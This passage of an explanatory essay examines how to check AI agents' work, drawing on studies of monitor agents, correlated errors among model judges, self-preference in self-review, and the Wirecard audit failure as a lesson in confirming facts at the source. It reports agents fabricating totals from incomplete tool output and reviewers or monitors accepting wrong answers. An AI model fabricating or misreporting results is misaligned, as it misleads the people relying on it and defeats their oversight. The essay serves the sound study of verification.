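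Some of the gain in correct answers may come from a stronger model's advice. The experiment didn't test the final checks alone, so it can't separate their effect from that of the advice. The two Llama agents improved most, from 19% to 39% and from 33% to 55%. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated less with the monitor, but its share of correct answers fell by 5.7 points. The recalculation step misread some tasks, such as those asking for a converted total, and rejected correct answers, so a corrected version might do somewhat better.

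With partial data, the full monitor lowered fabrication by only about six points, and the version with code-only final checks didn't lower it at all. The monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 partial-data runs. The honesty instruction failed here too, because an agent that doesn't detect missing data can't report it. Written reasoning helped, as Yang, Song and colleagues also found with the Qwen models, but more than a third of the partial-data runs that used it still ended in a wrong answer.

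### The March total passes every check

Suppose this monitor supervises the shop's agent. The payments tool returns 100 orders with a success message, so no error appears and the monitor doesn't watch the agent's steps. The agent answers $41,200. The software adds up the 100 retrieved orders, gets $41,200 and accepts the total. If the agent also states that there were 100 orders, that matches too. The model then confirms that the answer gives March sales, as the owner asked.

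Each check did what it was meant to do. They compare the answer with what the agent received, and what the agent received was incomplete. The same checks would catch several other mistakes in the same task:

| What goes wrong | Evidence that exposes it | Is it in the agent's record? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent adds the 100 orders up to $42,100 | The order amounts | Yes |
| The tool refuses access and the agent invents a total | The refusal, with no sales figures | Yes |
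| The agent reports February's sales | The owner's question | Yes |
| The agent ignores the cursor for the next page | The cursor | Yes, but the monitor doesn't look for it |
| The connecting software drops the cursor and thirty orders | The bank deposit | No |
| The tool lists a $400 order as $40 | The bank deposit | No |

The record is enough to detect a fault that leaves a contradiction or a visible gap in it. A developer could improve the monitor by having it look for a cursor or a result of exactly 100 rows, and by triggering it on those signs as well as on errors. To detect the last two faults in the table, someone has to fetch evidence that the agent never saw.

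Checking an agent's work doesn't always require another model. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested software that read an airline's database before an agent changed a booking, and blocked the change if it broke the airline's rules. With the software, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many runs produced almost the same gain. In one task, a customer gave false information to obtain a forbidden cancellation. Agents handled it correctly in all 16 attempts with the software and at most once in 16 without it.

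Rules written as code can also be wrong. The rule about cancellations blocked 161 changes, all correctly, while a rule about baggage blocked 42, only two of them correctly. The method also works only for rules that a program can check using recorded data.

### Different models, the same mistakes

When code can't check a model's answer, a developer may have a second model review it. This works only if the second model tends to be right where the first is wrong.

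*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one collection of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice among the wrong answers. On another collection, with more options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

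The overlap can be greater in a specialised field. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one of the 15 had the right answer.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed this overlap as a number of independent votes. Nine models from seven families judged how one sentence related to another, for example whether it followed from it or contradicted it. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r:

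**Effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)**

With nine judges and the measured correlation of 0.391, the effective number of independent judges is 9 ÷ 4.128, or about 2.18. Adding more judges at the same correlation could not raise it above 2.6. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, which is useful but far from the near-certainty that nine independent judges would provide. Answers were scored against the majority view of 100 people, so a few of the models' errors may be defensible readings.

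*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, so no vote among them could have produced the right answer to any of those 17.

Asking one model the same question repeatedly is an even weaker check. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed experiments that asked models graduate-level science questions 50 times each. When GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its attempts, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. Its consistency was therefore poor evidence that it was correct, although GPT-4.1 is an old model now and newer ones should get more of these questions right.

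### Models that review their own work

A model that reviews its own answer also tends to accept the mistakes in it. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six fairly small models on questions about medical images. When the models reviewed their own answers, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones. Depending on the model, the odds of accepting an error were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the error was its own than when it was another model's. This happened even though the researchers hid which model had written each answer.

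In an independent check, hospitals should hide the first answer from the second checker. When the models answered again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, 79.0% of the new answers still repeated the error or were compatible with it. Unlike a nurse recounting pills, who can make a different mistake or none, a model that looks at the same image again will often misread it in the same way.

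Asking the model a narrower question worked better. Jin and colleagues had the model produce a rival answer and identify a visible detail that the two answers disagreed on. The model then examined that detail without seeing either answer, and kept the original only if what it saw supported that answer. This lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that hid the first answer. For the March sales, the detail could be whether the list contains any orders from the last week of the month.

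The conversation in which the review takes place also matters. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models to write software fixes and rate whether they were correct. In a fresh conversation, the ratings separated working fixes from broken ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.99). When a model rated its fix in the same reply that contained it, the AUROC fell to 0.89, mainly because the model rated broken fixes too generously. Merely telling a model that it had written the work made little difference. A developer can therefore avoid much of this bias by starting a new conversation for the review.

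But not all models favour their own writing. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, gave 20 models pairs of answers that two other models had scored as about equally good. LongCat-Flash-Chat consistently chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43.4% for a designated answer when both came from other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed no clear bias. These are preferences between good answers, so a model that doesn't favour its own writing could still miss its own factual errors.

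### When a second model adds a separate check

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a reviewing model helps by comparing the share of correct answers among those it accepts with the share among all answers. If 60% of all answers are correct and 75% of the accepted ones are, the gain is 15 percentage points. Across 37 models and nine sets of problems, gains were smallest when models reviewed themselves and generally largest when the reviewer came from a different model family. Gains were also larger for mathematics and logic puzzles than for factual questions. A reviewer can check a finished sudoku without being able to solve one, but it has to know a date to check it.

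*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) seems to contradict the advice to use a model from a different family. The researchers had pairs of models judge the same claims, which neither model had written. On three of their data sets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. When the researchers used linear probes to read each model's internal state, pairing different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second type of probe it rose slightly.

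The two studies measured different things. A reviewer from another model family doesn't recognise the first model's reasoning as its own, so it is less likely to accept it uncritically. That advantage disappears when both models judge a third party's claim, but any false beliefs they share remain. Gorbett and colleagues also had the models answer without reasoning first, so a reviewer that works through the evidence may do better than these figures suggest.

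Consistency checks can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. A developer asks each model about a claim and its opposite in separate questions, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. The test misses a model that is consistently wrong, so passing it is only weak evidence that a model's answers are correct.

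For a faulty tool, new evidence makes a bigger difference than a new model. Jeffries tested reviewers as well as agents on the historical archive whose search tool reported 20 documents when 4,772 matched. He took 46 false answers that agents had written from misleading tool outputs of this kind, and had two models from other companies review each one. They accepted these shares:

| Question to the reviewer | Tool output only | Tool output and the missing facts |
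|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

Reviewers who saw only the tool output missed the same errors as the agents, and asking them a stricter question didn't help. When reviewers were also given the missing facts but asked only whether the tool output supported the answer, they still accepted most of the false answers, perhaps because the output did support them. They rejected every false answer when they had the facts and were asked whether the answer was correct. The sample covers only two kinds of misleading output, so it doesn't show that reviewers will always succeed under these conditions.

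A reviewer for the March sales should therefore start in a fresh conversation, preferably with a model from another family, and receive the bank deposit and the fee rate along with the 100 orders. It should be asked whether $41,200 is the correct total for March, rather than whether the orders support that figure, because the orders support it even if the total is wrong.

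## Wirecard and the auditor's scepticism

A deposit figure can expose an accounting error only if it comes from the bank. At Wirecard, a German payments company, the accounting firm EY relied on third parties to tell it how much money was in the bank. Wirecard collapsed in June 2020, after two Asian banks couldn't find accounts that should have held about €1.9 billion.

EY was Wirecard's auditor, the outside firm that examines a company's annual accounts and gives an opinion on whether readers can rely on them. For years it had given Wirecard an unqualified opinion, meaning it approved the accounts without reservations.

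### Balances confirmed by a trustee

Wirecard processed card payments for merchants. In its third-party acquiring business, outside partners did the processing for customers Wirecard had found. On paper, this business produced half of Wirecard's revenue and all of its profits, according to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report*.

Wirecard had promised to cover the partners' losses, such as those from reversed payments. As security, it supposedly left cash in escrow accounts that a trustee managed on its behalf. The partners paid most of what they owed into these accounts, so the money never had to reach an account that Wirecard controlled.

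In October 2019, after the *Financial Times* had questioned whether some of the customers existed, Wirecard's supervisory board hired a second accounting firm, KPMG, to investigate. KPMG's *Report concerning the independent special investigation* (2020) describes the evidence available for 2016 to 2018:

| Evidence | Who produced it | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly balances of the escrow accounts | The trustee | Whether a bank held the money |
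| Statements of fees due to Wirecard | The partners | Whether the card payments had taken place |
| Screenshots and minutes of quarterly meetings | Wirecard and the partners | Whether the systems on screen held real payments |
| Account statements showing €85 million received | Wirecard's own bank | Where the other €1 billion had gone |

Bank statements therefore covered about 8% of what the partners had supposedly paid. For the rest, KPMG had only the trustee's confirmations.

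KPMG found no difference between those confirmations and Wirecard's books. The two records could hardly disagree, because each quarter Wirecard posted a single sum that brought its own figure to the balance the trustee had confirmed.

### When the banks answered

EY audited Wirecard from 2009 and approved its accounts for 2014 to 2018. A parliamentary committee later appointed accountants from Rödl & Partner to study EY's working papers. Their *Bericht über die Ergebnisse des Ermittlungsauftrags* (2021) explains that they relied only on EY's written files, under the principle "not documented, not done", and couldn't rule out that other documents existed.

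They criticise EY's checks on the escrow money. The Irish Times quotes them as saying that, in the 2018 audit, the revenue "appears to have been validated only indirectly", through confirmations from the partners and the trustee. In Bloomberg News' *EY’s Wirecard Audits Faulted by German Parliament Investigator*, a person familiar with their first report says that EY's evidence came from the company's statements and not from neutral parties such as banks.

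It is harder to establish whether EY ever wrote to the bank in those years. According to a case study on the website Unfolding Values, OCBC, the Singapore bank that supposedly held the money, said it had no such accounts and had received no request from EY between 2016 and 2018. This account is secondhand, but it fits what the parliamentary investigators found.

By the time of KPMG's investigation, the money had supposedly moved to two other banks under a new trustee. Evidence about these accounts arrived by several routes in 2020:

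| Date | What arrived | Route |
|---|---|---|
| 19 February | Statements from one bank | Electronic copies |
| 4 March | Assurance that the bank held the money for Wirecard | Spoken, from an employee at a branch |
| 5 March | Statements from the other bank | Electronic copies |
| 16 and 17 March | Confirmations from both banks, addressed to EY | Scans that EY passed to KPMG |
| By 18 June | News that neither bank could find the accounts | From the banks |

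KPMG didn't accept the March confirmations as proof. It wanted each bank's responsible central office to reply to it directly, but the pandemic had delayed those replies. In its report of 27 April, KPMG wrote that it couldn't yet judge whether the confirmations were reliable.

On 18 June, Wirecard announced that the two banks could not find the accounts, according to Fortune's *High-flying German fintech Wirecard plunges as millions go missing* (2020). Wirecard then admitted a "prevailing likelihood" that the money didn't exist, as Accountancy Age's *EY’s Wirecard audit exposes potential fraud* (2020) reports. The company filed for insolvency on 25 June.

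### The written rules for confirming a balance

The International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which many countries use, contain rules about this kind of evidence. ISA 500 ranks evidence by its source and how it reached the auditor. Evidence from an independent outside source is generally more reliable than evidence from the company, and evidence the auditor obtains directly is generally more reliable than evidence that arrives through somebody else. Documents are generally better than spoken assurances, and originals are better than copies. There are exceptions, since an outside source may be badly informed or have an interest in the result.

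ISA 505 covers external confirmation, in which a third party replies to the auditor directly and in writing. The auditor has to keep control of the request from beginning to end, because a dishonest company could interfere at any point:

1. The auditor decides what to ask. A company that drafts the request could leave out an account with a large debt.
2. The auditor chooses who should answer. A company could suggest an accomplice.
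3. The auditor checks the address. A company could supply one that leads back to its own staff.
4. The auditor sends the request. A company that sends it could replace it or never post it.
5. The reply goes straight to the auditor. A company that receives it first could alter the figures.

If the reply looks doubtful, the auditor must get further evidence, and if no reply comes, the auditor must test the balance another way. Rödl & Partner judged EY by the German standards EY had applied in these audits, but the German rules on confirmations follow the same principles.

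The trustee's letters are hard to rank under these rules. They were written confirmations from outside Wirecard, so they seem to rank fairly high. But the trustee was reporting what a bank's records supposedly contained, and the bank was the system of record for the balance. KPMG also saw no evidence that anyone had assessed the trustee's reliability before appointing it. An auditor who checked only for a written third-party confirmation could have marked that check complete every year.

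### A file that agreed with itself

Auditors also have a duty of professional scepticism, which ISA 200 defines as an attitude that includes a questioning mind, alertness to signs of possible error or fraud, and a critical assessment of evidence. They have to keep this attitude even after years of honest dealings with the managers. But the standard allows them to accept a document as genuine unless they have a reason to doubt it. An audit would take too long if they had to authenticate every invoice.

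The standards give examples of such reasons, including missing documents, copies where one would expect originals, and long delays. The list can't be complete, and most items on it also occur in honest companies.

KPMG's work on Wirecard shows how difficult it can be to tell whether data are authentic. Wirecard provided more than 200 million transaction records for December 2019 from its new platform. KPMG compared them with the partners' statements and found differences of at most 0.017%. Its analysis wasn't finished, but it had so far seen nothing that raised significant doubts about the data's authenticity. Wirecard's insolvency administrator later concluded that the partner business had probably never existed.

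The same file also contained several oddities:

- The first trustee resigned in the last quarter of 2019, around the time KPMG began, and stopped answering requests.
- Wirecard chose the new trustee on the old one's recommendation, and KPMG saw no evidence of any check on it. The board resolution appointing the new trustee came about three months after the handover.
- The bank statements that KPMG received didn't mention Wirecard.
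- Wirecard said that it had no formal minutes of its 2016 and 2017 meetings with the partners, but in April 2020 EY gave KPMG minutes of those meetings.
- At one of the banks, the confirmed balances were €1,000 lower than the statements implied.

The explanation for the last of these was that the trustee had supposedly paid in €1,000 of its own to open each account, and the bank's confirmation counted only Wirecard's share. That is possible, but a sceptical auditor might still wonder why a bank that could separate Wirecard's money from the trustee's hadn't named Wirecard on the statements.

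No single oddity proves much, but together they can justify a further check. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that the money is missing, and that each of the five oddities is twice as likely to appear if the money is missing as if it is not. If the oddities are independent, they multiply the odds by 2⁵ = 32, which raises the chance to about 3%. If each is three times as likely, the chance rises to about 20%. Either figure is far too low to justify accusing anyone, but more than high enough to justify insisting on a reply from the bank before approving €1.9 billion.

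These numbers are invented, and oddities are easy to collect once the outcome is known. The arithmetic is also easier than recognising that a trustee's resignation is relevant to the bank balance, and then remembering it when the next odd document arrives with its own explanation. An auditor who resolves each query separately starts again from one in 1,000 every time.

### Whether auditors can learn scepticism

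Experiments suggest that scepticism depends partly on a person's starting assumption. Quadackers, Groot and Wright (2014), in *Auditors' Professional Skepticism*, gave 96 auditors from a large firm in the Netherlands an audit case and two questionnaires. One measured a neutral, questioning attitude, and the other measured distrust of people in general. Distrust predicted sceptical decisions better, particularly when the case described a riskier company. But this was a correlation, so it doesn't show that telling auditors to be suspicious would lead them to make the same decisions.

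Training can help with a narrower skill. Plumlee, Rixom and Rosman (2015), in *Training Auditors to Perform Analytical Procedures Using Metacognitive Skills*, taught auditors to think of several explanations for an unusual figure, then test them and discard those that didn't fit. Auditors who learned both steps were more likely than untrained ones to find the right explanation. However, the task had a known answer and the auditors knew that the figure was unusual, whereas at Wirecard somebody had to notice the problem first.

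Even a well-trained auditor may have reasons to keep quiet about a suspicion. In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (2016), Brazel and colleagues asked experienced auditors to evaluate a junior colleague who had investigated a suspicious figure. The evaluators gave lower ratings when the investigation found no error, even though the decision to investigate had been just as reasonable. Since most suspicions turn out to be unfounded, auditors who work under such supervisors will learn to raise fewer of them.

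All three experiments used written cases, so they provide little evidence of how often training would expose a real fraud. In its investigation, KPMG also saw the trustee's confirmations but called the evidence insufficient, citing the existing doubts about the revenue. KPMG's staff weren't necessarily more sceptical by nature than EY's. The supervisory board had hired them to examine an accusation, and they had to meet a forensic standard of proof, which is stricter than that of an ordinary audit.

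### The case for a simple failure to follow rules

One could object that we can learn nothing about tacit judgment from Wirecard because EY just skipped a step. On this view, a rule required EY to get reliable evidence, EY should have asked the bank, and a trainee could have sent the letter.

The official findings strongly support this view. Germany's audit regulator, Apas, fined EY €500,000 and banned it for two years from taking on new listed audit clients in Germany. Apas found gross negligence, according to The Irish Times' *German watchdog finds EY’s Wirecard audits grossly negligent* (2024), and PYMNTS reports that it called the breaches of duty "grave" and "repeated". The parliamentary investigators also found that EY hadn't fully applied professional guidelines and had relied on executives' verbal assurances on key questions.

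But the 2016 audit doesn't fit so easily. According to the Bundesgerichtshof's *Urteil III ZR 438/23* (2025), a judgment of Germany's highest civil court, EY told Wirecard on 16 March 2017 that revenue booked in 2015 and 2016 lacked adequate evidence, and that it might have to qualify its opinion. EY repeated the threat on 29 March, but gave an unqualified opinion on 5 April.

EY's auditors had therefore been sceptical, at least for a while. They had noticed a problem, understood that it was serious and told the client. Within a week, something persuaded them to give their approval, and the parliamentary committee couldn't understand how the documents it had seen justified that decision. EY also knew the business well. Rödl & Partner write that it had demonstrably studied the third-party model in depth.

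The rules required auditors to obtain enough suitable evidence, but an auditor who noticed a problem still had to decide whether the new documents settled the doubt. Yang and colleagues' agents also needed to do more than notice the problem.

On balance, the objection is right about the cash but too strong about the revenue. If EY had sent a request to the bank itself and received the reply directly, it would very probably have discovered the missing balance, whatever the auditors thought of Wirecard's managers. But no single letter could have settled whether thousands of card payments had taken place. EY would have had to choose which systems, merchants and contracts to examine, and judge when it had enough good evidence.

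EY maintains it was the victim of a fraud. In June 2020, it accused Wirecard of deliberate deceit and of giving false statements about the escrow money during the 2019 audit, according to PYMNTS's *EY Says Wirecard Gave False Statements During 2019 Audit*. Christian Orth, a senior EY partner, told the parliamentary committee that criminals had managed "to deceive everyone – including us at EY", as The National's *EY partner says firm fell victim to criminals at Wirecard* reports. EY has also said its auditors acted professionally and in good faith. It dropped its appeal against Apas's penalties to end the proceedings, but said it didn't agree with all the findings.

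EY has a point that auditors can't be expected to recognise every false document. But auditors are meant to control confirmations because a company may deceive them, and this control works without anyone having to spot a forgery.

More evidence may emerge from the courts. In its December 2025 judgment, the Bundesgerichtshof ordered EY to tell Wirecard's insolvency administrator what its audit files for 2016 to 2019 contain, let him inspect them, and answer questions about the 2016 audit. Glade Michel Wirtz (2026), a law firm, reports that the same court later held that a lower court should not have suspended a lender's suit against EY.

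Investors have had less success. In October 2026, the court kept claims against EY out of a combined case about false information to the capital market, according to Knauth's *Wirecard-Skandal* (2026). Wirecard's managers, not EY, had published the accounts. Investors can still sue EY separately for breaching its duties as an auditor, and none of these rulings decides whether EY owes them money. A criminal court in Munich plans to give its verdict on Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, and two other defendants on 14 January 2027 (*WDH/Wirecard*, 2026). The defendants dispute who committed the fraud, but not that it took place.

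### A payout report and a bank balance

The rule about confirmations is easy to adapt for an agent, which should query the system of record through a channel that the checked party doesn't control. Suppose the shop's agent has a March sales total of $41,200 and needs to check it against the bank. It has two tools, one that exports a payout report from the shop's own accounting software and one that connects to the bank.

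The payout report has a column headed "Bank deposits", but the software calculated it from the same 100 orders, so it matches the wrong total, while the bank's own record does not. Like the trustee, the first tool describes what is in the bank, but its report does not come from the bank.

A developer could write the rule in these steps:

1. Name the system of record for each important fact before the task begins. For money received, it is the bank.
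2. Take the bank's address and login from settings that neither the agent nor the accounting software can change.
3. Ask an open question, such as "What deposits arrived in March?", without supplying the expected total.
4. Read the reply directly from the bank, and store it before any other program can edit it.
5. If the bank doesn't answer, mark the total as unconfirmed. Don't replace the missing reply with the payout report.

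The second step takes more care than it seems to, because a tool's name doesn't show where its data comes from. A tool called "get bank balance" may read a copy that the accounting software saved last week. An agent can't detect this from the output, so the developer has to trace the connection once and test it, for example by making a small deposit and checking that it appears in the tool's output.

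A hurried agent is most likely to skip the fifth step. KPMG had statements, scans and a branch employee's word, and still reported that it couldn't reach a conclusion. An agent with three weak documents that agree should do the same. Their agreement adds little if all three could have come from one source.

An agent can follow this rule without being suspicious. Sending a bank confirmation took an auditor some effort and might have annoyed the client, but an agent can fetch a balance in seconds, so it can check every month even when nothing looks wrong. For facts that have a system of record, routine checks can replace much of the scepticism that EY needed.

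Other facts have no such record. Suppose the bank confirms $51,313, but ten of the thirty recovered orders come from new customers who share one delivery address, and the owner is about to show the sales figure to a lender. Every order has a number, a payment and a receipt. The agent can't learn from the bank whether the owner sold to ten employees of the same office or bought the goods himself to make March look better.

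Telling the agent to be sceptical probably won't be enough. Shah and Ozgur told their agents to be sceptical in the prompt, and a single false article still misled them. The agent could also keep a list of unexplained details during the task and record who supplied any later explanation. At the end, a fresh reviewer could read the whole list, propose several explanations, and name the evidence that would distinguish them, much as Plumlee and colleagues trained auditors to do. In this case, the reviewer might ask for the delivery company's records or contact a few of the customers. Nobody has yet tested whether this works for agents, and it still depends on the agent finding the shared address strange enough to list.

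## Which practices can be written as agent behaviour and which need judgment

A developer can easily instruct an agent to get the March deposits from the bank, but it is much harder to instruct it to find it strange when ten new customers share an address. Most checking routines include some steps that are rules and others that rely on tacit judgment, which is skill that a practitioner exercises reliably but can't fully state as rules.

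### Four questions about a check

Four questions help to separate the two:

1. Can a developer state in advance when to make the check?
2. Can the agent reach the evidence?
3. Can the agent decide between pass and fail without knowing the right answer?
4. Does a failure always call for the same response?

For the page limit test, all four answers are yes. The agent makes it whenever a list arrives and can count the rows itself. Exactly 100 orders is a failure whether the shop really had 130 orders or 3,000, and the response is always to request the next page. The answers for the other practices are more mixed:

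| Practice | Can state when | Evidence in reach | Pass or fail without the answer | Same response | Instruction for an agent | Catches the March error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-quality test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Before the call, write down the expected count and the page limit. If the count equals the limit, get the next page. | Yes |
| Reconciliation | Yes | If connected to the bank | Yes | No | Compare sales less fees with the bank's deposits, and explain every difference. | Yes |
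| Lateral reading | Yes | Usually | Partly | No | Before using a new tool, read its documentation and reports of its faults, and record its limits. | Yes, if they mention the limit |
| Newsroom rules | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Find the original source for each claim, and confirm the main one with a second, independent source. | Only through the second source |
| Independent check | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Work out the answer by another method, and submit it before seeing the first answer. | Yes, if the method avoids the page limit |
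| Monitoring agent | Yes | Only what the first agent retrieved | Yes | Yes | Recalculate the total from the retrieved rows, and return the answer for revision if the two differ. | No |
| Bank confirmation | Yes | If connected to the bank | Yes | Partly | Ask the bank which deposits arrived. If it doesn't reply, mark the total as unconfirmed. | Yes |
| Professional scepticism | No | Depends on the doubt | No | No | List unexplained details, and have a fresh reviewer read the whole list. | Only if the round number looks odd |

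The monitor's recalculation is easy to write down, but it misses the error because it uses only the 100 orders that the first agent retrieved. Reconciliation is harder to automate because each difference has its own cause, but it reveals the $11,349 surplus. A developer who automated only the simplest checks could easily end up with checks that the $41,200 figure passes.

The developer can change some of these answers, for example by connecting the agent to the bank so that it can get the evidence. The answers about pass or fail and about the response are harder to change because they depend on what is being checked.

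### Judgment inside a written checklist

*Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (2026) includes a prompt for a verifier, a model that evaluates each tool result before the agent continues. The verifier checks that the tool ran without errors and returned the expected format, that its arguments match what the user wanted, that the result respects limits such as access permissions, and that it satisfies the objective of the step.

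The 100 March orders meet the first three criteria, so the outcome depends on the last one. That criterion is the right one to include, but the verifier can apply it correctly only if it knows or suspects that March had more than 100 orders, and the prompt gives it no way to judge that.

Even a detailed written policy doesn't always make a good check. *Think Before You Act* (2026) presents JevAct, which converts an organisation's policies into two kinds of check. One kind uses software to test recorded facts directly, and the other uses a separate decision model to estimate the answers to questions about the conversation. JevAct can hold back an action or stop the agent from finishing too early, and it can tell the agent what to revise. Across 11 agents, it consistently improved results on telecom tasks and on a general test of tool use, but results on airline tasks were mixed.

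Even well-written checks leave four kinds of judgment. One is choosing what to check. The shop's monthly report might contain 20 figures, each based on several tool outputs, and the agent can't investigate all of them thoroughly. A rule can send large amounts and irreversible actions for review, but a small amount can matter more than a large one if the error behind it repeats, as when the shop charges 8% sales tax instead of 9% on every order.

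Someone also has to decide which differences matter. Suppose the bank deposit is $13 too low. That is small compared with $51,313, and a tolerance of $20 would hide it. But $13 is exactly ten cents for each of 130 orders, so the payments company may have raised its fee.

Recognising that something is odd is the hardest of the four to write down, because no rule has failed yet. Once the shared address turns out to matter, a developer can add a rule that flags new customers with the same address, but the next problem will probably look different.

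Finally, the agent has to decide when to stop checking. It should stop when no likely result of another check would change what the owner does. This is a better rule than requiring a fixed number of sources, since GPT-5 sometimes opened five or six articles in Shah and Ozgur's experiment and still gave the false figure. If the owner only wants to know whether March sales exceeded $50,000, a total of $52,900 that agrees with the bank is enough. For a tax return, the agent should keep looking for a missing $400 order. But to apply this rule, the agent has to understand what the owner will use the answer for.

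### Skill and standing

Other parts of a professional check require standing, a recognised right or responsibility to act. When EY signed its opinion on Wirecard's accounts, it accepted legal duties, and Germany's regulator could penalise it for breaching them. A model might write an equally good opinion, but no regulator can fine it, so a person or company has to be responsible for its mistakes.

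Getting an answer from a source also depends on who is asking. Software can make a phone call or send an email, but a press office answers AFP partly because AFP is a well-known news agency. A bank will discuss an account only with people the customer has authorised.

More capable models won't remove these limits, but people and institutions can. For example, the shop owner can give the agent read-only access to the bank account or let it write to suppliers in the shop's name. Authority doesn't guarantee skill, though, and Citibank's approver, who had the authority to release the payment, misunderstood the software in the same way as the maker and the checker.

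Rules for handing a decision to a person often combine the two. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this one:

**Escalate if p < τ, or if the action is irreversible, or if its cost exceeds B**

Here p is the agent's estimated chance of success, τ is the lowest acceptable chance, and B is the most the agent may spend without asking. An agent that was always right, and knew it, would never escalate under the first condition. But if B were $1,000, it would still ask before sending a supplier $3,000, because the owner decides on spending above B.

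### Knowing more than one can tell

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples is recognising a face. Most people can find a friend in a crowd of strangers, but they can't describe the friend well enough for someone else to find them.

The sociologist Harry Collins later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). Relational tacit knowledge is what people could state but haven't, perhaps because they keep it secret or don't realise that others lack it. Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the body, as in riding a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge, such as knowing what counts as a normal excuse for a late payment, comes from taking part in a society or profession.

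An agent's developer can obtain some unwritten knowledge by asking for it. A shop owner, for example, may know that one supplier always sends its invoices late but never have mentioned it. Bodily skill, another kind of unwritten knowledge, matters little for checking records. Collins considered collective knowledge the hardest kind to give to a machine, because people acquire it through social life and it keeps changing.

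Polanyi and Collins explain why a checker may be unable to put a skill into words. Their explanation doesn't show whether the skill is real, because people can be just as unable to explain a prejudice.

### When a checker's intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied experts who use intuition well, such as fire commanders. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they reached largely the same conclusions, though they had expected to disagree. They treat intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings an answer to mind from memory.

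For a person's intuition to be trusted, the environment must contain cues that are reliably linked to what happens next, and the person must have had a chance to learn them through long practice with rapid, clear feedback. An experienced fire commander's feeling that a building will collapse can meet both conditions, but a trader's feeling about a share price usually can't, because a reliable public cue would already have changed the price.

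One of their examples is very close to tacit judgment in checking. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the cues they used. Some of these cues weren't yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. One of the researchers and a new colleague then confirmed the findings with nurses from a second hospital and wrote a training programme for new nurses. Much of the nurses' tacit judgment could therefore be made explicit.

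An accountant looking for the cause of a discrepancy can often check her guess directly. If she suspects a missing page of orders, she can get the page and see whether the amounts agree. A fact-checker who suspects that a lobbying firm runs a website can often find out within minutes.

Conditions are much worse for recognising fraud. Kahneman and Klein write that auditors who are expert in "hard" data, such as the money customers owe a company, may do much worse with signs of fraud. Their only source is a personal communication from the researcher James Shanteau, but the claim fits their theory, because frauds are rare and auditors may learn of a missed one only years later or never.

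Rare faults limit learning even when nobody is dishonest. Suppose one monthly sales report in 500 contains a silent fault that somebody later discovers. An accountant who checks the reports of 20 shops sees 240 a year, so she would learn of about one such fault every two years. Even if she were careful and experienced, she could have had almost no practice at recognising them.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century doctor who often predicted which patients would develop typhoid. He felt each patient's tongue without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease and made his predictions come true. Auditors also get misleading feedback when they receive lower ratings for investigations that find nothing.

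Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy because it depends largely on how well the information fits together. According to Kahneman and Klein, weak and repetitive evidence tends to make people too confident. The records of Wirecard's escrow money were this kind of evidence, since they agreed with one another and came from the same few sources.

### Practice and feedback for agents

Tool faults often give an agent good cues, such as a row count equal to the page limit or a week without orders. The feedback an agent gets on its mistakes is usually much worse. Its task ends when it reports an incorrect figure of $41,200, and if the owner discovers the error in May, the model that made it normally doesn't change.

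An agent could also learn from repeated attempts without any change to the model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, tests this by having models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game. *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported little evidence that the models learned from experience. In a later update, Epoch AI wrote that frontier models have scored above the median human on average since the release of GPT-6 Astra. Each sample consists of eight practice games and two scored games, and the better of the two scores counts. A high score could therefore come from learning during the practice games or from playing well from the start.

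A developer can plant thousands of faults and score a model's response to each, which gives the model far more feedback during training than an accountant gets at work. The training that Yang and colleagues tried had small or inconsistent effects, but it used only a few hundred examples. Planted faults are also limited to the kinds that somebody has thought of.

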